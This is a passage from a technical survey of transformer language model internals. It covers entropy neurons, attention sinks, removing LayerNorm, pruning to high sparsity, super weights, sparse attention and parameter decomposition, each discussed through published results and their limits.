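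Stolfo and colleagues selected six entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small and compared them with 100 random neurons on 25,600 tokens. The total and direct effects were about the same for the random neurons but differed substantially for the entropy neurons, where the direct effect was sometimes only a small fraction of the total. The six make up 0.2% of the layer's 3,072 neurons, but the researchers chose them for close study and did not count every entropy neuron in the layer. They found similar neurons in six other models with up to 7 billion parameters.

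The strongest of the six seems to act as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right, and prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong. Its effect is clearest on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, which makes the model very confident during the second half. When they capped this neuron's activation at its first-half average, entropy in the second half fell by up to 70%.

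To find what activates the neuron, they also disabled three induction heads, which find and continue repeated text. They forced each head to attend only to the first token, which replaces the head's output with its own default instead of zero or a mean. The neuron's activation fell almost to its level in the first half of the text, so the heads that detect repetition help activate it.

Entropy neurons count as infrastructure because they control scale in the same way whatever the text is about. Stolfo and colleagues found another general-purpose group, token frequency neurons, in Pythia 410M, a small open model. These neurons shift the prediction towards or away from each token's overall frequency, which is a reasonable default when the context gives few clues. They change the token scores directly, so their effect doesn't depend on the normalization layer.

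### Signals that hardly reach the vocabulary

Infrastructure in earlier layers also uses directions that barely affect the scoring matrix's output. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) calls the weakest 5% of directions "dark", which is 256 of the 5,120 directions in LLaMA2-13B.

Parts of a network might write to the dark directions simply because they have nothing to contribute. Cancedda tested this by removing directions from the residual stream and measuring the loss on 405 short English texts. In the first half of the network, removing dark directions raised the loss more than removing random ones. When Cancedda filtered the output of the fourth layer's MLP, the loss stayed high until the dark directions were restored, no matter how many others were kept.

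That MLP writes a very long vector onto the start token, almost entirely in dark directions. The layer appears to be the one where Sun, Chen and colleagues saw massive activations arise in the same model. Many later heads use the start token as an attention sink.

To separate the sink from other possible uses of the dark directions, Cancedda also swapped the filtered part of the residual stream between texts instead of deleting it. The start token's vector is the same in every text, so the swap changed every token except the sink. Restoring the dark directions then no longer caused a sudden drop in loss. When Cancedda filtered only the start token, the sudden drop returned. In this model, these directions therefore mainly support the sink.

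The model still worked after losing many other directions, as long as the dark ones were kept. Removing the next-weakest quarter of the directions after layer 12 raised the loss by 11%, from 2.47 to 2.74, so these directions matter, but less than the dark ones. Removing 10% of the directions early in the network, including dark ones, made the model repeat meaningless fragments. When the same number were removed but the dark ones were kept, it wrote a sensible paragraph about grizzly bears.

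The role of dark signals on other tokens is less clear. Some ordinary tokens also attract steady attention from many later tokens, and from about layer 13 their vectors have an unusually large dark part. But those vectors don't resemble the start token's, and Cancedda leaves open whether these tokens are additional sinks.

### Removing LayerNorm from a trained model

Entropy neurons work only because a normalization layer rescales the final vector, which raises the question of how much a model needs normalization. Heimersheim (2024) removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. LayerNorm normally divides each token's vector by the standard deviation of its entries. Heimersheim replaced this divisor with a fixed average, leaving a linear operation that the neighbouring matrices can absorb.

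Fixing all the divisors at once broke the model beyond repair. The loss either stayed far above 20 or stopped being a valid number, even with further training. Heimersheim therefore removed the normalization layers gradually and let the model adapt:

1. Fix the divisor before one MLP layer, train for a short time, and continue through the network.
2. Do the same for the inputs to the attention heads' queries and keys, and then for their values, which are more sensitive.
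3. Fix the divisor of the final normalization layer.
4. Give the first token and end-of-text markers the same divisor as all other tokens. Their vectors are much longer, so they have a separate one until this point.

The procedure took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The best resulting model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a gap of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. By that estimate, removing per-token division, which has no parameters, hurts the model about as much as removing a fifth of its parameters.

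Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). They added a training penalty for differences in vector size between tokens. The next table shows how much higher the loss was in the models without LayerNorm than in models that had the same extra training but kept it.

| Model | Web text (also used for the extra training) | The Pile, filtered |
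|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | +0.067 | +0.065 |
| GPT-2 Medium | +0.025 | +0.063 |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.014 | +0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.025 | +0.017 |

On the filtered Pile, Baroni and colleagues report larger gaps, between 0.025 and 0.096, because they compare against the original models. Some of that difference comes from the extra training, which made even the models with LayerNorm worse on this text. Longer training didn't close the gap, so normalization seems to provide a small, lasting benefit.

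The averages in the table also leave out rare failures. "Filtered" means that Baroni and colleagues excluded texts containing tokens that never occur in the training text, such as tabs and control characters. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for the model that kept it. Three of the 10,000 samples caused almost all the difference, with losses in the millions on single tokens, while the median loss was nearly normal. A part that keeps magnitudes in range may therefore look almost dispensable on ordinary text but still prevent a breakdown on unusual input.

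Removing LayerNorm also made the models overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.03.

Baroni and colleagues then used these models to check how entropy neurons work. They mean-ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium. In the original model, this lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, it changed neither. The three neurons' weights look much the same in both models, and their output vectors are still long and point in directions that the scoring matrix maps to nearly zero. But without LayerNorm, that length no longer lowers the model's confidence, so the neurons no longer serve as infrastructure.

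Losing these neurons doesn't fully explain the effects of removing LayerNorm. In a version of GPT-2 Small that kept LayerNorm, ablating the top three entropy neurons lowered the entropy to that of the version without LayerNorm, but the two versions' losses still differed by about 0.06. The role of entropy neurons may also vary with model size, since Baroni and colleagues report that ablating the top three in GPT-2 XL shifted confidence in the opposite direction.

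Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium left most attention sinks in place. With LayerNorm, the length of the first token's vector grew from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. Without it, the length stayed between 300 and 500, but the share of heads with a sink fell only from 55% to 45%. This supports the finding that sinks don't require massive activations.

### Why the final normalization layer is different

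Most normalization layers prepare the input for attention heads or neurons, but the final one sets the scale of the model's output scores. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) argue that the final layer therefore acts as a scale anchor during training.

With the final normalization layer, doubling the last vector doesn't change the token scores, because the layer divides by twice as much. Training therefore can't lower the loss just by making the vector longer. Without the layer, doubling the vector doubles every score. If the correct token scores 2 points higher than the only alternative, its probability is 88% and the loss is 0.127. Doubling the scores raises the probability to 98% and cuts the loss to 0.018, although the model has learned nothing new about the text.

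Kanavalau and colleagues prove that training pushes the vector's length up in this way whenever the correct token has the highest score. When it doesn't, larger scores can raise the loss, so the proof doesn't guarantee growth overall. In their experiments with small models trained on children's stories, the scores grew rapidly once the final normalization layer was removed. A penalty that held the vector's length near a fixed target largely stopped the growth.

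They removed normalization more smoothly than Heimersheim. Each layer's output is a mixture,

g × (normalized vector) + (1 − g) × (vector with a fixed rescaling)

and training gradually lowers g from 1 to 0 in all the chosen layers together. Applied only to the layers inside the network, this raised the loss of models with 1 million to 30 million parameters by 0.7–1.5%. Removing the final layer as well, with the penalty in place, raised it by 0.8–1.8%. The second version was less reliable, and one run at the 9-million-parameter size ended with an unusually high loss.

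The method also avoided the extreme failure in GPT-2 XL. On the unfiltered Pile, the loss was 2.53 with the final normalization layer kept and 2.65 with every normalization layer removed, compared with 130 for the model from Baroni and colleagues. Their penalty made vectors similar in size but didn't set what that size should be. The lower loss can't be attributed to that difference alone, because the removal schedules also differed, but it shows that removing normalization need not cause such failures.

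The 30-million-parameter model generated text 15–18% faster without its internal normalization layers, although they have almost no parameters. The gain could differ in larger models, and Kanavalau and colleagues haven't tested their method on modern models with billions of parameters.

Overall, GPT-2 depends on normalization much as Llama models depend on massive activations, but a short period of retraining removes most of that dependence.

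### "Routing neurons" in GPT-2's last MLP

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) divides the 3,072 neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small into 27 with readable roles and about 3,040 whose contributions are too entangled to describe individually. Balogh calls the 27 a routing program. If this description is right, less than 1% of the layer's neurons serve as infrastructure that organizes the work of the rest.

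Seven of the 27 are consensus neurons, which are active on most tokens. The other 20 handle exceptions, which are tokens that don't fit the usual pattern. Five of these push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and", ten mostly lower the scores of wrong candidates, and five respond to boundaries such as paragraph breaks. Neuron 2123, one of the five that promote common words, indicates whether the exception group is active.

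The link between the two groups is strong. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) reports that neuron 2123 fires on 94.7% of tokens when none of the consensus neurons fire, and on 0.5% when all seven do. None of 1,000 random selections of similarly active neurons produced a difference close to this size, and an untrained network did not show the pattern.

The mutual exclusivity between neuron 2123 and the consensus neurons is also less impressive than it looks, because neuron 2123 fires on only 11.3% of tokens. Each pair is 93–98% exclusive, meaning that both neurons fire on only 2–7% of the tokens where at least one does. For the pair with a reported exclusivity of 95.7%, two unrelated neurons with the same firing rates would reach about 89%.

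Ablation gives little support for calling these neurons a control system. Zeroing neuron 2123 changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, and Balogh accepts that the neuron indicates the layer's state without causing it. It could not cause that state, because all neurons in an MLP layer receive the same input at the same time and none can switch another on or off. This is also the last layer, so there are no later heads or neurons to route anything to.

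Zeroing larger groups had modest effects.

| Neurons set to zero | Number | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Push towards common words | 5 | +0.2% |
| Lower wrong candidates | 10 | +1.3% |
| Respond to boundaries | 5 | −0.3% |
| All exception neurons | 20 | +2.1% |

The five neurons that favour common words account for 54% of the exception group's output by size, yet removing them makes almost no difference. They seem to duplicate a default that the rest of the network already supplies. The ten neurons that make wrong candidates less likely matter more, but ruling out particular words is closer to task computation than to routing.

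Balogh also tested neurons that an existing method identifies as storing facts. Across 20 factual prompts, an average of 7.3 of the method's 20 top-ranked neurons were in the group of 27, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. The method selected mostly the same neurons for every fact, and zeroing the top 20 raised the correct answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average. So the neurons it selected in this layer probably don't store these facts, though earlier layers could.

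*Darkness Visible* goes further and suggests skipping the last MLP when all the consensus neurons agree, because the MLP lowers the correct token's average probability by 0.02 on those tokens. But the companion paper found that removing the MLP on such tokens raised perplexity by 10.1%, so skipping it would do harm by the measure the model was trained on. The two results are compatible because perplexity depends on the average loss rather than the average probability. Suppose the MLP lowers the probability of one correct token from 80% to 75% and raises that of another from 1% to 3%. The average probability falls, but the average loss improves from 2.41 to 1.90.

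Both papers are single-author work on a 124-million-parameter model, and their figures don't always match. *Darkness Visible* reports that neuron 2123 exceeds an activation of 1.0 on 11.3% of tokens, while *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* gives 6.2% for the same threshold, model and text source. The descriptions of what consensus neurons respond to come from inspecting the tokens that activate them most, without independent checks.

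The pattern didn't appear in GPT-2 Medium or Large, but the reported test was weak. It covered layer 11 in both, which is the last layer only in GPT-2 Small. In Medium it used neuron 2123 again, although neuron numbers don't correspond across separately trained models. Balogh predicts that larger models have a similar structure in their own last layers, and these results neither confirm nor rule that out.

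### How far a linear map can replace an MLP

Even if few neurons control the layer, much of what an MLP does may be simple enough to replace with a linear map, which multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant, with no gates or thresholds. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* cites an earlier paper by Balogh, which estimates that linear maps can replace about 50% of MLP computation in GPT-2 without raising perplexity.

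Balogh fitted the best linear map from each layer's inputs to its outputs and measured the error. The error averaged between 8 and 12 in the first four layers and rose to 44 in the last. Part of that rise could come from larger outputs in later layers, because the error was not measured relative to output size.

More complicated smooth formulas didn't capture what the linear map missed. On the tokens with the largest errors, polynomials explained at most 6% of the remaining variation in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. An exception was paragraph breaks, where a cubic could replace the last MLP's output without raising perplexity.

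Balogh concludes that the MLP sorts tokens into two groups, those that need nonlinear processing and those that don't, but the direct evidence is thin. The on-off states of eight neurons predicted with 79.2% accuracy whether a token was among the 25% that most needed nonlinear processing, but predicting "no" for every token would be 75% accurate.

Replacing an MLP with a linear map does not show that the MLP is idle or infrastructure, because a linear map's output depends on its input and it can still do task computation. The saving depends on how many tokens the replacement works for. A single linear map for a layer of GPT-2 Small needs about 590,000 weights, an eighth of the MLP's 4.7 million. If the map works only for some tokens, the model has to keep the full MLP for the others, so the replacement saves computation but no parameters.

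## Pruning and decomposition: how many parameters are needed

Pruning ranks all of a network's weights and removes as many as possible. This seems a more direct way to find out how many parameters the network needs than ablation, which tests parts that researchers choose in advance, such as a head or a neuron. The number needed depends heavily on how much the remaining weights are retrained and on which abilities the model has to keep. Recent methods can set 99% of a language model's weights to zero and still leave a model that predicts text, though much worse than the original.

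### How pruning scores a weight

A typical method gives every weight a score and sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero. The simplest score is magnitude, the weight's absolute value, which ignores the size of the number that the weight multiplies. Wanda, a widely used method for language models, includes it:

score = |weight| × (size of the weight's input over a sample of text)

Suppose four weights feed the same neuron.

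| Weight | Typical size of its input | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 30 | 1.50 |

To remove half of the weights, magnitude pruning deletes the bottom two and Wanda deletes the top two. The last row is like a weight that multiplies a massive activation. Such a weight can have a large effect even when it is tiny.

Wanda's score still leaves out how much the rest of the network depends on the neuron. Methods that use gradients include this too. A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a weight changes. In a trained network the average gradient is close to zero, because training has already made the small changes that help. Some methods therefore use the curvature h, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from its current value. The estimated cost of removing a weight w is then

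½ × h × w²

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, estimate h from the average squared gradient, which the training algorithm already tracks. A weight's gradient is its input times the gradient with respect to the neuron's total input, so this score roughly combines Wanda's product with the neuron's importance. If a product of 0.8 feeds a neuron with a typical gradient of 0.01, the score is ½ × (0.8 × 0.01)², or 0.000032. A product of 0.5 feeding a neuron with a typical gradient of 0.1 scores 0.00125, about 39 times as much.

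The choice of score can determine which part of a network looks dispensable. Jang and colleagues ranked all the weights of OPT-125M in one list and removed 70% of them. Magnitude pruning nearly emptied the attention value and output matrices but left the query and key matrices relatively full, because weights in different matrices have different typical sizes. Counting the surviving weights would therefore wrongly suggest that the model mainly needs routing. The curvature score spread the cuts more evenly and worked better. With 90% of the weights set to zero, it gave a perplexity of 43.8 after retraining, compared with 54.8 for magnitude.

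### From 90% of an image model to 99% of a language model

LeCun, Denker and Solla proposed the curvature score in 1989 under the name Optimal Brain Damage. Researchers later removed about 90% of the parameters from image-recognition networks without hurting accuracy, by deleting small weights and retraining the rest. In 2018, Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a network contains a small subnetwork that could have learned the task alone from its initial values.

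Retraining seemed to require too much compute for large language models, so most early methods pruned them in one step, using a small sample of text. Their results deteriorate quickly when more than 50–70% of the weights are removed, and recent refinements have helped only a little. With 80% of LLaMA3-8B's weights removed, *ROSE* (2026) achieves a perplexity of 172, compared with 203 for SparseGPT, an older one-step method, but this is still far too high for a usable model.

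Retraining allows much higher sparsity. Jang and colleagues removed weights from LLaMA-2-7B in 50 steps during the first half of a training run on 524 million tokens, so the remaining weights could adapt after each cut. The next table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for this method and for Wanda, with and without the same amount of retraining.

| Weights removed | Wanda alone | Wanda, then retraining | Gradual pruning with retraining |
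|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| 70% | 69.9 | 8.06 | 7.52 |
| 90% | 9,313 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| 95% | about 14,000 | 21.9 | 13.5 |
| 99% | about 640,000 | 44.5 | 19.7 |

In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reduced the computing resources needed for gradual pruning by adjusting only a small share of the weights at a time. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by its average absolute gradient. At 90% sparsity, perplexity was 21.0 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, 17.5 for the 13-billion version and 11.7 for the 70-billion version.

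These models are much worse than the originals. At 70% sparsity, perplexity rises from 5.47 to 7.52, which is a 19% increase in loss, from 1.70 to 2.02. The loss increases by 44% at 90% sparsity and by 75% at 99%. Even the 19% increase is far above the 2.9% limit from the studies of weak neurons, despite half a billion tokens of retraining.

Accuracy also falls, from an average of 60.2% on seven multiple-choice tests for the intact LLaMA-2-7B to 38.8% for the 90% sparse version from Randrianantenaina and colleagues. A version ruined by magnitude pruning, with a perplexity of about 48,000, still scored 32.8%, so their sparse model kept only about a fifth of the intact model's lead over the ruined one.

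Pruning reduces performance most on mathematics. Jang and colleagues' pruned version of Qwen3-8B scored 28.1% on GSM8K at 70% sparsity and 2.4% at 90% sparsity, compared with 87.6% for the intact model. One question was to calculate the weekly pay of someone who works 45 hours, with a higher rate after the first 40. The 70% sparse model worked out the overtime rate of $12 but added it once instead of five times. The 95% sparse model just repeated phrases from the question.

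### What a pruned model shows about the original

Pruning at high sparsity works mostly because of retraining. When Jang and colleagues deleted the 70% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights with the smallest magnitudes, perplexity rose to about 44,000, but retraining brought it down to 7.72. Retraining after pruning with Wanda and SparseGPT gave 8.06 and 7.74. The three methods choose weights by different rules. Their choices probably overlap, but the similar results suggest that many different selections of 30% of the weights are good enough to retrain from.

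The number of weights needed also depends on the amount of training. At 90% sparsity, the same gradual method gave a perplexity of 18.8 after 67 million tokens and 11.6 after 524 million tokens of more varied text. Because extra training changes the result, it does not measure how many weights the original model relied on.

Small models trained normally do almost as well as pruned models of the same size. When Jang and colleagues pruned OPT-1.3B to about as many weights as OPT-125M, its perplexity was 25.2, compared with 27.6 for OPT-125M. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, pruned to the size of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the figures were 12.0 and 12.9. Pruning with retraining therefore mainly measures spare capacity, or how small a network can be and still reach a given loss. As with the pruned translation models, it doesn't show that the deleted weights were unused.

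Removing weights also reduces memory and running time by less than the share of weights removed. With 95% of its weights removed, LLaMA-2-7B needed 2.19 GB of memory instead of 13.6 GB. That is about a sixth of the original rather than a twentieth, partly because the computer also has to store the positions of the remaining weights. The model generated text 3.2 times as fast, using software designed for sparse matrices.

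### Removing whole layers

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, engineers can also delete a whole layer and pass the stream to the next one. To choose which layers to delete, *ShortGPT* (Men et al., 2024) scores each layer as one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors entering and leaving it. If a layer adds a vector at right angles to the stream and a tenth as long, the similarity is 1/√1.01, or 0.995, and the score is 0.005.

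Removing 10 of LLaMA-2-13B's 40 layers this way lowered its MMLU score only from 55.0 to 52.2. In the same year, Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of neighbouring layers and briefly retrained the models. They found that some models could lose up to half their layers before question-answering accuracy collapsed (*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*).

These results come mostly from multiple-choice tests, so they probably understate the damage to longer written answers, as such tests did when researchers removed attention heads. The similarity score also favours removing deep layers, because the norm of the residual stream tends to grow with depth, so an update of the same size changes its direction less. The results show that many deep layers do almost nothing for these tests, but they don't show that those layers are infrastructure.

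### One weight or three experts can be essential

A model that can lose billions of weights may still depend on a single one. In 2024, Yu and colleagues reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that zeroing one weight in Llama-7B left the model unable to write sensible text and reduced its multiple-choice accuracy to chance. Zeroing thousands of other unusually large weights did little harm.

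The super weight is an output weight in an early MLP layer, and it helps create a massive activation. Zeroing it therefore removes much of the stored bias that later layers rely on. Putting the massive activation back by hand restored only part of the lost quality, so the weight must also have other effects.

Mixture-of-experts models can have a similar weak point. A 2025 paper, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that removing three of the 6,144 experts (0.05%) in Qwen3-30B-A3B made the model produce repetitive, uninformative text. These super experts also create massive activations, which the attention sinks depend on.

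Deleting a small random sample of weights would almost always miss such parts. If researchers deleted a random 1% of Llama-7B's weights, the super weight would survive 99 times out of 100, and they might conclude that any 1% is dispensable. A percentage of removable weights is therefore meaningful only with the rule used to select them.

### Attention with almost no connections

Pruning can also remove connections between tokens. An attention edge is a link through which one head passes information from one token to another. Softmax gives every available token a positive weight, so an ordinary head uses all its possible edges at least slightly.

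In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave each edge a gate that multiplies its attention weight by one or zero. They then continued training existing models with a penalty for every open gate. The penalty weakened whenever the loss rose above a target.

| Model | Original loss | Loss after training | Edges still open |
|---|---|---|---|
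| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The percentages are hard to compare because the models' inputs had different lengths. GPT-2's inputs were 64 tokens long, which gives each head 2,080 possible edges, counting each token's edge to itself. At 0.22%, that is fewer than five edges per head for the whole input. OLMo-7B's inputs were 512 tokens long, which gives each head 131,328 possible edges, and 0.44% of those is about 578, or slightly more than one per token.

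Draye and colleagues take these results to suggest that much of attention's computation is redundant. Some of it surely is redundant, because closing a head's edges to a no-op sink in this way changes almost nothing.

But training may also have found a new solution. The gates act after the softmax, so the remaining attention weights no longer have to sum to one. A head can close all its gates and add nothing, which wasn't possible in the original model. Training was also long (1.2 million steps for GPT-2 and 400,000 for OLMo-7B), and in GPT-2 it could change every weight. An extra term rewarded matching the original model's predictions, but a model can make the same predictions through a different computation.

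Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and nine in the sparse model to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer on a copying prompt. But on a task about choosing a later year, the sparse model needed more heads than the original when the same set of heads had to work for all examples. The researchers suspect that the sparse model uses different circuits for different examples of the same task.

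Closing the same edges in the original model without retraining would help settle the question. If its loss hardly rose, most of its edges were doing nothing useful. For now, the result shows only that a model can predict almost as well with very few edges, not that 99% of the original's edges were useless.

### Splitting weights into removable parts

Parameter decomposition avoids this ambiguity because it leaves the trained model as it is and rewrites its weights as a sum of simpler parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, Goodfire, May 2026) applied a new version of the method to a small but complete language model.

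Each part, or subcomponent, is a rank-one matrix with a read direction v and a write direction u. It takes the dot product of its input with v and outputs u multiplied by the result. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but a rank-one part needs only 1,536 numbers. The method allows more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, and the parts plus a remainder term sum exactly to the original matrix.

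A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, from 0 to 1. If the estimate is g, the subcomponent's multiplier m can take any value in the range

g ≤ m ≤ 1

A subcomponent with g = 1 is important and must stay fully on. One with g = 0 can be off, on or anywhere in between, and this should not change the model's predictions. Training adjusts the subcomponents and their importance estimates so that as few subcomponents as possible are important while this requirement still holds. It tests random multipliers and adversarial ones, which an algorithm chooses to do as much damage as possible.

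The requirement covers every combination of unimportant parts because a test that only removed them all at once would be too easy to pass. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5. Braun and colleagues' rule counts both as important, whereas the easier test could count both as unimportant.

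The rule also excludes one kind of decomposition that doesn't reflect how the model computes its predictions. Such a decomposition has a separate part for every text in the training data, and each part produces the right output for its own text. Keeping only the matching part would give the right output, but switching on some of the other parts as well would make it wrong.

### How many parts the model uses

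The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token vectors. The method allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. Each token used 205 of these on average, or 2.1%.

| Layer | Live subcomponents | Used per token |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
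| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Whole model | 9,972 | 205.0 |

The number of live subcomponents stayed about the same when Braun and colleagues halved, doubled or quadrupled the maximum number the method could use, so the total is not just a result of the limit they chose.

The model uses little of its capacity on any one token but most of it across different tokens, so the 2.1% doesn't mean that the model could shrink to a fiftieth of its size. A subcomponent has 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so 205 of them contain between 0.3 million and 0.8 million numbers, or 1–3% of the 28 million. All the live subcomponents together contain between 15 million and 38 million, roughly as many as the original matrices.

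Some subcomponents are clearly infrastructure. In the second layer, one query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. Together they direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention, while removing most others had little effect. Because no single head contains this mechanism, a count of attention heads would miss it.

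Routing in the second layer also looks different from routing in the blueprint. The query and key matrices contain half of the layer's attention parameters but only 63 of its 386 live attention subcomponents (16%). At least one of these 63 is closer to task computation than to infrastructure. It is a query subcomponent that mainly responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" when "it" or "there" comes before them.

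A subcomponent in the fourth layer seems to control the scale of the activations. In a test by Braun and colleagues, the model predicted a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing the fourth layer's other relevant attention outputs lowered the probability only to 0.498, but removing this subcomponent essentially destroyed the prediction. Because it strongly affects many later parts of the model, Braun and colleagues think it keeps the activations at their typical size.

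### Where the decomposition falls short

The selected subcomponents don't fully reproduce the model. The next table shows the loss for different selections and the share of its training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What stays on | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
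| Important ones fully, others by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the subcomponents with any importance raises the loss by 8.5%, to a level the model had reached about an eighth of the way through training. The "unimportant" subcomponents must therefore be useful together, even if each contributes very little.

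Adversarial multipliers do far more damage. Braun and colleagues measured the damage with KL divergence, the average extra loss from using one set of predictions when another is correct. After 20 steps of searching for harmful multipliers, the divergence from the original model was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3, so the altered model typically gave the original's predictions a probability tens of billions of times lower than the original did. The search could fully control only subcomponents with an importance of 0, which are supposedly removable, so some combinations of them are essential.

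The same problem affects explanations of single predictions. In "The princess lost her crown", the model predicts "her" after "lost" with a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six subcomponents raises this to 0.895. They carry the information that a princess is female and detect a verb likely to take an object. But when the other subcomponents are given adversarial multipliers, the probability falls below 0.0005. A selection that takes adversarial multipliers into account needs 150 subcomponents, and the probability still falls to 0.443 in the worst case.

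The six seem sufficient only because switching off everything else also removes the parts that favour other words. Many published circuits share this weakness. Of the 150 subcomponents, 95 also appear at the same positions in the circuit for "The prince lost his crown". This overlap could come from infrastructure, but the sentences are so similar that it could equally come from shared grammar.

Researchers have not yet settled how adversarially robust a good decomposition should be. A strong enough search can combine many tiny side effects of weights that normally don't matter, so almost everything might have to count as important in a perfectly robust decomposition.

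### Weights that exist as side effects

A residual stream with 256 entries has at most 256 mutually perpendicular directions, but a model may need to represent thousands of tokens and concepts, so their directions have to overlap. If two tokens' directions have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of 0.1, raising one token's score by 5 points also raises the other's by 0.5 points, even if the two never belong together. Researchers use the term superposition for packing in more directions than there are entries, and interference weights for the unwanted connections that result.

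In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured these connections in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied the model's matrices to find the direct effect of each token, position and learned feature on the others and on the output. This gave 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of parameters.

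In one example, the model has to complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The strongest direct connection from the last token, "IN", promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection can only make predictions worse. It usually does little harm because other parts of the model lower the score of "utions" enough to make it very unlikely.

Turner and colleagues measured how much each virtual weight changes the model's predictions, and used a sample to estimate whether removing a weight would raise or lower the loss. The loss started at 3.38. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised it by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

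The remaining 30% of virtual weights still number 99 million, about 34 times the parameter count, so this result doesn't mean that 70% of the model's parameters are spare. Each virtual weight is a product of several matrices, so editing one parameter can't delete it. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly as many as the model has parameters, the model's predictions became much worse.

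In a sample of 7,765 virtual weights, the most helpful 2.4% accounted for 90% of the total benefit, and the harmful ones cancelled about 8% of it. Harmful interference weights affect the output without helping with a task or supporting other computations. They result from storing many computations in limited space, and a complete account of a network needs a category for them as well.

### Training a network to be sparse

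A network whose weights are mostly zero has fewer connections that can interfere with each other. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained such networks on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

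Researchers compared a sparse model with an ordinary one on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss. Circuits in the sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in the ordinary model, which had a similar overall loss. One circuit closes strings almost perfectly with nine connections. Two neurons detect the opening quotation mark and its type, and an attention head then carries the type to the end of the string.

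These sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, so they are not an efficient core that was hidden inside an ordinary model. Counting nonzero weights also understates how much information the networks store, because the positions of those weights carry information too. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits on average, compared with 16 bits for its value in a common number format. This may help explain why making a network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowered its loss and made its circuits simpler.

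The circuits also leave out constant contributions, because Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside them with its mean. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, which found that small, readable circuits from such models can misrepresent what the model computes.

Finding even a very small circuit doesn't tell us which of its parts are infrastructure. One of Gao and colleagues' circuits decides whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. An early attention head averages a signal from the opening brackets, which gives a rough measure of nesting depth. A later head compares this measure with the score of an attention sink. In a flat list, the sink scores higher and the head adds almost nothing. In a nested list, other tokens score higher and the head makes two closing brackets more likely.

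Here the sink provides a default and also sets the threshold for a task computation. Pruning identified the connections the task needs, but not their function. Working that out took a researcher about a day per circuit, including experiments that changed individual activations.

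## Retraining: giving attention an explicit way to do nothing

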